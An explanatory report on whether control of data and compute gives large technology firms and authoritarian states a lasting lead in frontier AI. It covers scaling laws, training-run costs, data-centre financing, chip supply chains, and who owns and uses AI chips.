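# Centralised data and compute as an advantage for authoritarian states and large technology firms

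## What is claimed about centralised data and compute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on data and computing power, or compute. Large technology firms can gather both because they have money and users, as can governments, through tax revenue and the power to compel. Many writers conclude from this that AI favours organisations that are already large and centralised. Some add that it favours authoritarian states in particular, meaning states whose rulers face no free elections and few independent courts, media or associations.

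The dispute is mainly about whether a lead would last, and less about who leads today. A structural advantage is a lead that comes from an organisation's position and resources, and that rivals cannot remove with better ideas alone. Controlling most of the chips might give a firm such an advantage, but finding a clever engineering shortcut would not, because other engineers will find it too. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable at a given time, and the frontier developers that build them. The argument also combines several claims, and separating them requires some knowledge of what compute and data do inside a model.

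### How developers train and run a model

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, compare each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months.

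Post-training then prepares the model for use. Developers show it worked examples, reward answers that human raters prefer, or give it mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check. This stage takes less compute than pre-training but a great deal of human labour, though synthetic data (training material that AI models produce) is reducing it.

Inference is running a finished model to answer requests or do work. A model's training run happens once, but inference uses compute for every request, so a popular service needs chips long after training ends. Reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more compute per answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Earlier gains came mostly from bigger models,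 more data and more compute in pre-training. An account of AI power based only on the initial training run is therefore out of date.

### How researchers count compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a total number of FLOP gives the size of a training run. For ordinary language models there is a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. For models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N includes only the active ones.

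Frontier developers often keep N and D secret. When they do, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates training compute from the hardware used. For example, OpenAI disclosed that training its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of computing time on Nvidia V100 chips, added up across many chips. A V100 can perform at most 125 trillion operations a second. If the chips achieved 30% of that rate, the run used about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three, and the speculative ones, including its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, by a factor of about 31.

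The usual unit for stocks of chips is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given collection in rated speed. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit makes different makers' chips comparable, but it does not measure the speed they reach in use. Large training runs typically achieve only 30–50% of peak speed, because chips wait for memory and for one another. The unit also does not show whether the chips are linked in a cluster, so that they can work on one job, or scattered across separate server rooms.

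### Scaling laws

The belief that more compute and data yield better models has an unusually firm empirical basis. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, showed that a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

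L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, and lower is better. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/Nᵅ is the loss added by having too few parameters, and B/Dᵝ is the loss added by training on too little text. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the training runs. The published estimates were slightly wrong because the fitting software had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated them from the original chart and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

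Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. With the corrected constants, the formula gives it a size penalty of about 0.05 and a data penalty of about 0.13, for a loss of 2.00. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are both about 0.08, and its loss is 1.97. Although that loss is only 0.03 lower, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad test of exam-style questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

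They concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into model size. The newer advice still held after the constants were corrected, and after *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) measured the same chart again.

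The two penalties add up, which matters for the argument about centralisation because having plenty of one input does not make up for a shortage of the other. An organisation with unlimited chips but only Gopher's 300 billion tokens could never get its loss below about 1.95, however large its model. An organisation with unlimited text but few chips would also face a floor, set by its limited compute. The formula covers only models trained on each text at most once, not repeated training on the same data.

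The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. Ten times Chinchilla's compute, divided sensibly between model size and data, would lower the loss from 1.97 to about 1.92, which removes about a third of the error that training can remove. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) makes the same point from the 2020 curves, on which halving the loss took about a million times the compute. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is therefore only slightly behind on loss, which makes it harder to turn chips into a permanent lead. But each further step takes several times the compute of the last, which favours organisations that can keep multiplying their spending. Which effect dominates depends on how much a small drop in loss is worth in practice, which the formula doesn't measure. Forethought allows that financial returns may grow much faster than the technical measures do.

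Confident predictions about what a training run hundreds of times larger than those observed would achieve have weaker support than smooth scaling charts suggest. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for every curve that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. Extended far beyond the observed runs, these curves implied compute needs for the same target loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of that spread reflects imperfect fitting rather than real ambiguity in the data.

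### Four separate claims

The case that centralised data and compute confer an advantage contains at least four claims:

1. Frontier AI needs inputs that only large institutions can assemble.
2. Large technology firms hold those inputs.
3. Authoritarian states can assemble them more easily than democracies can.
4. AI makes centralised rule itself more effective.

**Only large institutions can assemble the inputs.** Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) state in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that if costs keep growing as they have, only the best-funded organisations will be able to pay for frontier models. The claim gains support if developers with the largest clusters keep producing the most capable models, and if cheaper efforts fall short across a wide range of tasks. A small developer reaching the frontier with modest hardware would be strong evidence against it.

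Cheap models made by distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, are weaker evidence against the advantage of centralised compute. Distillation can pass on much of a strong model's ability at low cost, but the strong model has to exist first, so it is evidence only that developers can follow a leader. Timing also complicates the test, because better methods keep lowering the compute needed for any fixed level of ability while the frontier advances. In the same year, it can become cheap to match the previous year's best model and unaffordable to match the current one.

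**Large firms hold the inputs.** This claim depends on whether "hold" means own or use. In the US, the largest data-centre operators, or hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They use some of their chips themselves, and all but Meta run large businesses renting chips to others. Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI are called neoclouds. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers, rent nearly all the compute they use, and Epoch AI counts rented chips under the company that owns them. A table of owners can therefore leave out some of the heaviest users.

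Evidence that a few owners hold large shares of the world's chips would support the claim. So would evidence that those owners can refuse a customer, favour their own laboratories or set the price, though this is harder to observe. Ownership matters much less if outsiders can rent the computing power they need on similar terms. Data needs a separate test, since a firm may have billions of user records that contribute little to a frontier model.

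**Authoritarian states can assemble data and compute more easily than democracies can.** The reasoning is that a government without independent courts or a free press can order companies to hand over records, ignore privacy objections, and direct money, land and electricity to data centres. A large data centre in an authoritarian state is weak evidence for this claim on its own. Better support would be a difference between authoritarian and democratic states of similar wealth and size, with signs that coercion produced it.

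China is the usual test case for authoritarian states, but it is an awkward one because it also has a huge economy and many engineers, and it faces US export controls on chips and chipmaking tools. In Epoch AI's ownership estimates, "China" means companies based there, not the Chinese government. "Sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for projects that non-US governments support, mostly covers chips that companies own. A system's location may not show who uses it either, since customers can use many systems remotely (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*). The claim would be weaker if state-funded chips sat idle, if official records never reached developers, or if democracies acquired more compute through private investment.

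**AI makes centralised rule more effective.** The historian Yuval Noah Harari is the best-known advocate of this claim, which concerns the use of AI rather than its development. A government that cannot build frontier models could still gain from them by buying a system abroad or downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run.

"Effective" also has two meanings that need different evidence. Rulers may get better at staying in power, for example by finding organisers before a protest begins, or at governing, for example by forecasting demand or spotting failing hospitals. Success at staying in power is not evidence of better governing. Testing either claim means comparing places or periods with and without the technology. Either claim is weaker if officials enter false reports into the system, or if the same tools help dispersed firms and citizens just as much.

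### Why chips and data differ as economic goods

Economists call a good rival when one person's use leaves less for everyone else. A chip's time is rival because a chip working on one firm's training run cannot serve another firm's customers at the same time. Data is non-rival. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2019) point out that any number of firms can use the same million labelled images at once. If machinery worked that way, they write, every car worker could use the whole industry's equipment at the same time.

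In the simplest version of their model, a firm's output is Dʸ × L, where D is the data it can use, L is its labour and the exponent y (η in their notation) is the importance of data. Doubling labour alone doubles output, but doubling both labour and data more than doubles it. Larger economies therefore gain an extra benefit from size, because more activity generates more data.

The data a firm can use, D, consists of data from its own customers and whatever share of other firms' data it is allowed to use. That share could technically be 100%, but firms and laws keep it lower. A company that fears being displaced by a competitor has good reason to hoard its data, even where society would gain from sharing. Hoarding is also practical because data is excludable. A firm can encrypt a large dataset to keep it from others, whereas engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs.

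So a lead in compute and a lead in data are lost in different ways. A firm that loses half its chips loses half its capacity, but a firm whose data is all copied still has the data and only loses exclusive access to it. Share of the total is therefore a sensible first measure of a lead in compute. The number of records a firm or state has collected is a poor measure of a lead in data, because the lead depends on whether rivals can get the same information, or a good enough substitute, elsewhere. A finished model is like data in that anyone with access can copy its parameters, but it also depends on compute because each copy needs chips to run.

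### General-purpose models and narrow systems

Frontier models are general-purpose. They write text, translate and produce computer code, and they learn from text and images on almost every subject. A narrow system does one job, such as face recognition, which compares the face in one picture with faces in a stored collection. Developers train a face recognition system on many pictures of the same people in different light and from different angles. To identify people with it, a police force also needs cameras and a file of portraits labelled with names.

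Specialised data can matter far more in narrow systems than its volume suggests. Jones and Tonetti give the example of software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. It learns from images paired with pathology reports and patients' outcomes, which hospitals have and the open web mostly lacks. A state that issues identity cards similarly controls official portraits. Those portraits may give it excellent face recognition but do almost nothing for a model that writes software or proves theorems. It is therefore hard to judge a country's position in frontier AI from its lead in surveillance cameras, or its policing from a lead in frontier models.

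The boundary is not strict. Developers can train a general-purpose model further on, say, radiological images, so the owner of a specialised archive can use an expensive model that someone else built. A security service could also use a general-purpose model, which it may have rented or downloaded, to read intercepted messages in dozens of languages, work that once needed many human readers.

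## Why does frontier AI need large clusters, and what do they cost?

The argument that only large institutions can build frontier models rests largely on compute. A frontier training run is far too big for a few machines and has to finish before better chips and methods make it outdated, which pushes developers towards very large clusters.

### From one chip to a cluster

One Nvidia H100 would take about 46,000 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This assumes the chip runs at 35% of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

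Developers therefore typically divide the work by making many copies of the model, spreading each copy over a group of chips because it does not fit in one chip's memory, and giving each copy a different batch of text. After every batch, the groups must combine their corrections to keep the copies identical before the next batch can begin. This exchange happens many thousands of times in a training run, and chips do no useful work while they wait for one another.

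Fast links between chips therefore matter almost as much as fast chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that Nvidia's H800 achieves a smaller fraction of its rated speed than the H100, which has the same rating but faster links and memory. Links are also expensive. In the frontier training runs that Cottier and colleagues examined, the network joining the servers accounted for 17% of hardware and energy costs on average, compared with 44% for the AI chips. Developers can train models across scattered machines, but slow connections make this much harder.

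The largest AI data centres have grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the leading sites in mid-2024 had the computing power of about 100,000 H100 chips, and Colossus 2 in Tennessee was due to have the equivalent of 1.4 million in 2026. The US think tank IFP expects the largest clusters to need about a million chips and five gigawatts of power by 2030, and warns that engineers will need new techniques to synchronise so many chips.

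### Why a run must finish within months

A developer with a tenth of the chips could in principle run them for ten times as long, but chips and training methods improve in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become about three times as efficient and a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation. On these estimates, a developer who starts a year later gets about 4.05 times (3 × 1.35) as much effective computation per dollar.

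Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and a run lasts L years, using the chips and methods available when it began. What the run achieves is then proportional to:

L / 4.05ᴸ

A longer run has more computing time but starts with worse technology. The expression peaks at L = 1/ln 4.05, or 0.71 years (about 8.6 months). This matches Epoch AI's central estimate of the longest run worth doing, which has a range of 6 to 14 months. The model is simple, and developers can soften the limit by adding new chips partway through a run, but it shows why training for longer is a poor substitute for having more chips. A developer would need about 64,000 chips to finish the run described above in 8.6 months. With 10,000 chips, it would take more than four and a half years.

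Frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit on run length around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers who want to keep increasing training compute at the same pace will have to add chips faster.

### Power, cooling and the cost of a campus

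In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Columbia Business School economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) works out what a typical AI campus costs, starting with a site that draws 200 megawatts (MW). Cooling and other overheads leave about 167 MW for the computing equipment, enough for roughly 1,170 racks at 142 kilowatts apiece. Each rack holds 72 chips, so the campus has about 84,000.

An ordinary server rack draws 5–10 kilowatts, and moving air can cool it. Above 100 kilowatts per rack, operators increasingly have to pipe liquid directly to the chips. Many existing data centres would need extensive rebuilding to house such racks, which reduces the advantage of companies that already own a lot of them.

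The whole campus costs about $8.2 billion:

| Part of the campus | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computing equipment, including the racks | $5.6 billion |
| Buildings and cooling | $2.2 billion |
| Additional power infrastructure | $0.4 billion |

At the same rate, a one-gigawatt (GW) campus costs about $41 billion. Other estimates are close, but they don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion, but it counts only the power for computing equipment towards the gigawatt, whereas Van Nieuwerburgh also counts the power for cooling. On Epoch AI's basis, Van Nieuwerburgh's figure would be about $49 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information.

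Electricity is a small part of the cost. At the price and usage Epoch AI assumes, a gigawatt of computing equipment uses about $0.6 billion of electricity a year. The site's total annual cost is about $8.5 billion, with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. Getting enough electricity to the site is a much bigger problem than its price. A 200 MW campus uses about as much as 170,000 US households, almost continuously, and needs its own substations and high-voltage lines. Grid capacity, transmission access and permits can take several years to secure. Van Nieuwerburgh considers them the binding constraint in many places, ahead of land or internet connections. Construction can be fast. At the sites it tracked in 2025, Epoch AI expected the first gigawatt between 1 and 3.6 years after building began.

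### What a training run costs

Denain and Wu convert the size of a training run into money with this formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Rated speed is in operations per second, utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at 35% utilisation and a rent of $2 an hour, the calculation is:

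1. 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600 ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour
2. 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.25 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 400 million chip-hours
3. 400 million × $2 ≈ $800 million

On 100,000 chips, the run would take about 167 days. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any particular model. Within the ranges that Denain and Wu consider, the same run could cost $600 million (at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour) or $2.8 billion (at 15% utilisation and $3 an hour).

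The rental price also understates the barrier to entry, because somebody has to buy the chips first. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, counting electricity and the hardware's depreciation during the run. Buying that hardware would have cost $800 million, 20 times as much. In the worked example, 100,000 chips at the H100's launch price of $34,000 would cost $3.4 billion, before servers, networking and buildings. A developer can rent instead only if an owner has 100,000 linked chips to spare for half a year and trusts the developer to pay.

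The final run is also only a small part of what a developer spends. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. This is a sample of only three companies, and the estimates have wide margins, but final runs took a minority of the spending at all three. Cottier and colleagues had assumed in 2024 that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research compute as on final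 runs, although that budget also covered work for later models.

This split helps followers as well as leaders. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a company that can learn this from others might avoid much of the cost. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not.

Cottier and colleagues, still the usual reference for the long-run trend, found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The newest figures cover companies' total spending on compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch puts the growth at a factor of four a year for Anthropic and three for OpenAI. These totals include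 the cost of serving customers, so they are not the cost of a single model. They are a better guide to the cost of staying at the frontier, because a developer has to pay for experiments and for running its products as well as for training.

### A narrow supply chain

Money buys compute only if someone can make the chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes a chain with very few firms at each step:

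- **Design.** Nvidia's chips provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use by late 2025. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design their own.
- **Manufacture.** Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan.
- **Memory.** SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside each chip.
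- **Equipment.** ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features on chips.

Competition in chip design is growing. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Their combined computing power was twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. TPUs give buyers an alternative to Nvidia, but TSMC makes both companies' chips, and both need the same kind of memory. Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, uses a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for about 6% of chips in 2025.

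Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint at the end of 2025, and its share of a chip's component costs has risen from 52% in early 2024 to 63%. Even so, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a company has to buy about 2.5 times as much computing power each year to keep the same share of new chips.

None of the firms at the tightest bottlenecks in this supply chain is a leading AI developer. A hyperscaler has to wait for TSMC and the memory makers however much money it has, and those suppliers could in principle sell to anyone. The supply chain limits how many organisations can have large clusters at once, but which ones get them depends on who can secure supplies first.

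### What institutional power means here

Large institutions have several practical advantages in that queue, and cash is only one of them.

Credit may matter most. A builder of data centres borrows against the rent it expects to receive, so lenders want a tenant that is certain to still be paying in ten years. The five US hyperscalers have investment-grade credit ratings. In March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public rating and could not have supported financing on this scale alone. They got their compute through agreements with hyperscalers, "effectively renting their balance sheet strength and creditworthiness".

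A company with good credit can commit to renting computing capacity for five or ten years. That commitment lets another company build the capacity and secures it before competitors can bid for it. The renter also takes the risk that demand will fall before the contract ends, which a small company can rarely afford.

A customer that can order years ahead is also attractive to suppliers when chips are scarce. It is hard to establish how much priority such a customer gets, because most supply contracts are private. Even the biggest buyers sometimes wait. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside companies were late in delivering capacity.

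Company size helps less directly with permits and power, which are local. A site with a large grid connection, finished permits and an experienced builder is worth far more than an empty field. Smaller firms, including the developers that Anthropic uses, own many such sites. Big companies have an advantage mainly because they can sign with several developers at once.

### From cash to debt

The five US hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment) more than quadrupled from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projects over $800 billion for 2026, and results so far fit that projection. The four companies other than Oracle spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and their full-year guidance adds up to $720–740 billion, according to Fitzgerald.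 Analysts' forecasts for hyperscalers in 2027 average about $1.1 trillion, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

Until recently these companies could pay for all this out of what their businesses earned, but their spending is growing faster than their earnings. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year, while operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, was growing only about 23%. If those trends continued, the five companies' combined capital expenditure would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's had already done so, while Microsoft's would not until 2028. At Amazon, the cash left after investment fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026).

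The companies have responded by borrowing, selling shares and leasing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, recently raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. Meta is leasing its Hyperion data centre, which is planned to have about 2 GW of capacity and cost around $30 billion. Meta first owned the whole project, then sold 80% to outside investors, and will rent the finished site. Debt covers nearly 90% of the project's assets, at an interest rate about one percentage point higher than on corporate bonds, according to *美国砸10万亿美元梭哈AI？* (2026), an article by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) that summarises Van Nieuwerburgh's research. This arrangement costs Meta more but keeps its own reported debt low. According to the same article, the large cloud companies have $2.4 trillion in leases and purchase commitments that are not on their balance sheets.

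Relying on lenders changes the hyperscalers' advantage. They can build more than they could with their own cash, but only while lenders believe in future demand, whereas a company with spare cash can keep building through a bad year. All five companies remain profitable, so the borrowing is straining their finances but has not yet caused a crisis.

The equipment also ages quickly. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a given chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release. A cluster bought today therefore gives its owner only a temporary lead, but the ability to keep buying new ones might be a lasting advantage.

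### Will investors fund newcomers?

The obvious objection is that investors can lend a new company the money for chips if its model is good enough, so its lack of size won't matter. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is the best available test of this argument.

In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure, at a time when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. By August 2026 investors had committed nearly that much in debt, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes. The debt is in two parts:

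- **Chips.** A company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt.
- **Buildings.** Project companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres. They rent the space to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which provides it to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the losses.

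Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, and the evidence supports that for Anthropic. However, lenders mostly relied on the credit of Broadcom and Google, much older companies that profit when Anthropic uses more chips. Only $4.5 billion of the debt, about 9%, had no backing from either company. Investors charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on the largest portion that Broadcom backs. Part of that gap exists because the lenders with Broadcom's backing also get repaid first.

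Anthropic then went public in November 2026. The offering raised a record $81 billion at $83 a share and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (The Business Times, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*, 2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments*, 2026).

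Anthropic has promised to spend far more than even that sum. Souissi (2026), in *L'IPO d'Anthropic, argent et pouvoir*, calculates from the company's filings that it raised about $216 billion from share sales in 2026 and has committed $901 billion to compute and infrastructure. The gap is less alarming than it looks, because only $70.7 billion falls due within twelve months, the contracts run as late as 2036, and $186 billion of the total is conditional or cancellable. But future revenue has to cover most of the rest.

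Many of the same companies are on both sides of the ledger:

| Company | Anthropic shares bought in 2026 | Anthropic's spending commitments to it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $20.0 billion | at least $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | $5.0 billion | at least $110.0 billion |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | $161.2 billion |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | at least $47.2 billion |

Nvidia bought another $10 billion of shares, and TSMC and Micron bought smaller amounts. Anthropic now has access to compute on a scale that few hyperscalers could have imagined in 2020, but hyperscalers and chip suppliers helped it get there, and it owes them a large part of its future income. Investors will fund a newcomer, but this one still depends on the incumbents.

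Anthropic also already had one of the leading models when lenders committed most of this money, so its success is little evidence of how a company that has yet to train one would fare. A better test would be a developer with no hyperscaler or chip supplier behind it that borrowed enough for a gigawatt. The closest case so far is the $4.5 billion of unbacked debt, which would pay for roughly a tenth of a gigawatt campus. Money already looks tighter further from the frontier. The Information described capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck when it introduced a panel with executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three companies that rent out AI chips.

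## Which companies own AI compute, and who gets to use it?

A few US companies own most of the world's AI chips, but they rent many of them to other companies. Anthropic is one of the biggest customers, and it rents partly from firms with competing models. How much the owners gain from their position therefore depends on whether they rent to rivals, at what price and on what conditions.

### Who owns the chips

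Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. It owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, with its own TPUs making up nearly 4 million of that total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips.

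No public register records who owns AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many each designer has sold since 2022 and divides them among the buyers. Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign, but Nvidia has many customers. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from the company's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It splits that half using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital expenditure and sometimes adjusts it. For example, analysts' figures gave Meta 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024, but Meta's spending grew so fast the next year that Epoch AI raised its share to about 13%.

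The combined figure is more reliable than the figure for any single company because Nvidia's statements limit how wrong it can be. In both, Epoch AI counts a chip when its designer books the sale, which may be months before the chip is running in a data centre. Both also rely on rated speed, which understates recent growth in what the chips can do for AI agents working through long tasks. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for this kind of inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated computing power grew 2.6-fold.

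The five companies' share may not keep rising. Nvidia reported that its other customers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026. Google's share is also becoming harder to measure. Epoch AI used to assign every TPU to Google, but this no longer works because Anthropic has started buying its own TPUs. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, or 40% of all the AI compute Google owned at the end of 2025.

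### Where the chips are, and who used to own them

US companies also build data centres abroad, so ownership doesn't show where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China. IFP puts the US share at roughly 75%. Epoch AI's 72% is close to the five hyperscalers' 71% only by coincidence. The 71% covers those companies' chips worldwide, while the 72% covers all chips in the US, whoever owns them.

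Private ownership on this scale is recent. In Pilz and colleagues' sample of AI supercomputers, companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The sample covers only a minority of the world's machines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the change is too large to be explained by sampling error. Companies gained share by building new machines much faster than governments and universities, which kept the ones they had.

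Academic researchers now compete for chips with some of the world's richest companies. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, warns in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that rising costs could price out researchers and scientists.

### Owning chips and using them

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave estimates of how much compute five leading US developers were using at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference combined:

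| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

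OpenAI owned almost no chips but may have used more compute than Google DeepMind, even though Google owned a quarter of the world's supply. DeepMind has to share Google's chips with the company's cloud business, and Google can't rent out the chips that DeepMind uses. Google expected to give about half of its computing capacity in 2025 to the cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models.

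The estimate for OpenAI rests on stronger evidence than the one for Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix of models that Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave almost the same number, 1.64 million chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The evidence on Anthropic comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a wider gap than the power figures do, although Anthropic also uses cheaper chips.

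The estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip designers had sold about 20 million by then, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that some had not yet been installed. If chips take three months to go into service, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If chips take six months, only 12 million were running, and the share rises to 51%. The five developers therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

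Cloud customers use some of the remaining chips to run smaller developers' models and open-weight models, and other companies use some for AI in images, biology and robotics. Google and Meta also need huge numbers of chips for recommendation systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. Outsiders estimated in mid-2025 that Meta used about half its compute for recommendations and half for frontier AI. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 30% rise in the time people spend on Instagram videos, so moving those chips to frontier AI would reduce its advertising revenue.

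### How soon could two developers use most of the compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates what would happen if that difference continued. Suppose the two companies together use 20% of the world's compute today. After t years, their share is:

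20% × (4/3)ᵗ

It reaches 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after nearly five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the result depends heavily on the growth rates. The first row below uses its assumptions, and each of the others changes one of them:

| Starting share | Growth of the two developers, per year | Growth of the world total, per year | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
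| 20% | 4× | 3× | 4.8 |
| 15% | 4× | 3× | 5.8 |
| 20% | 4× | 2.5× | 2.9 |
| 20% | 3.5× | 3× | 9.0 |

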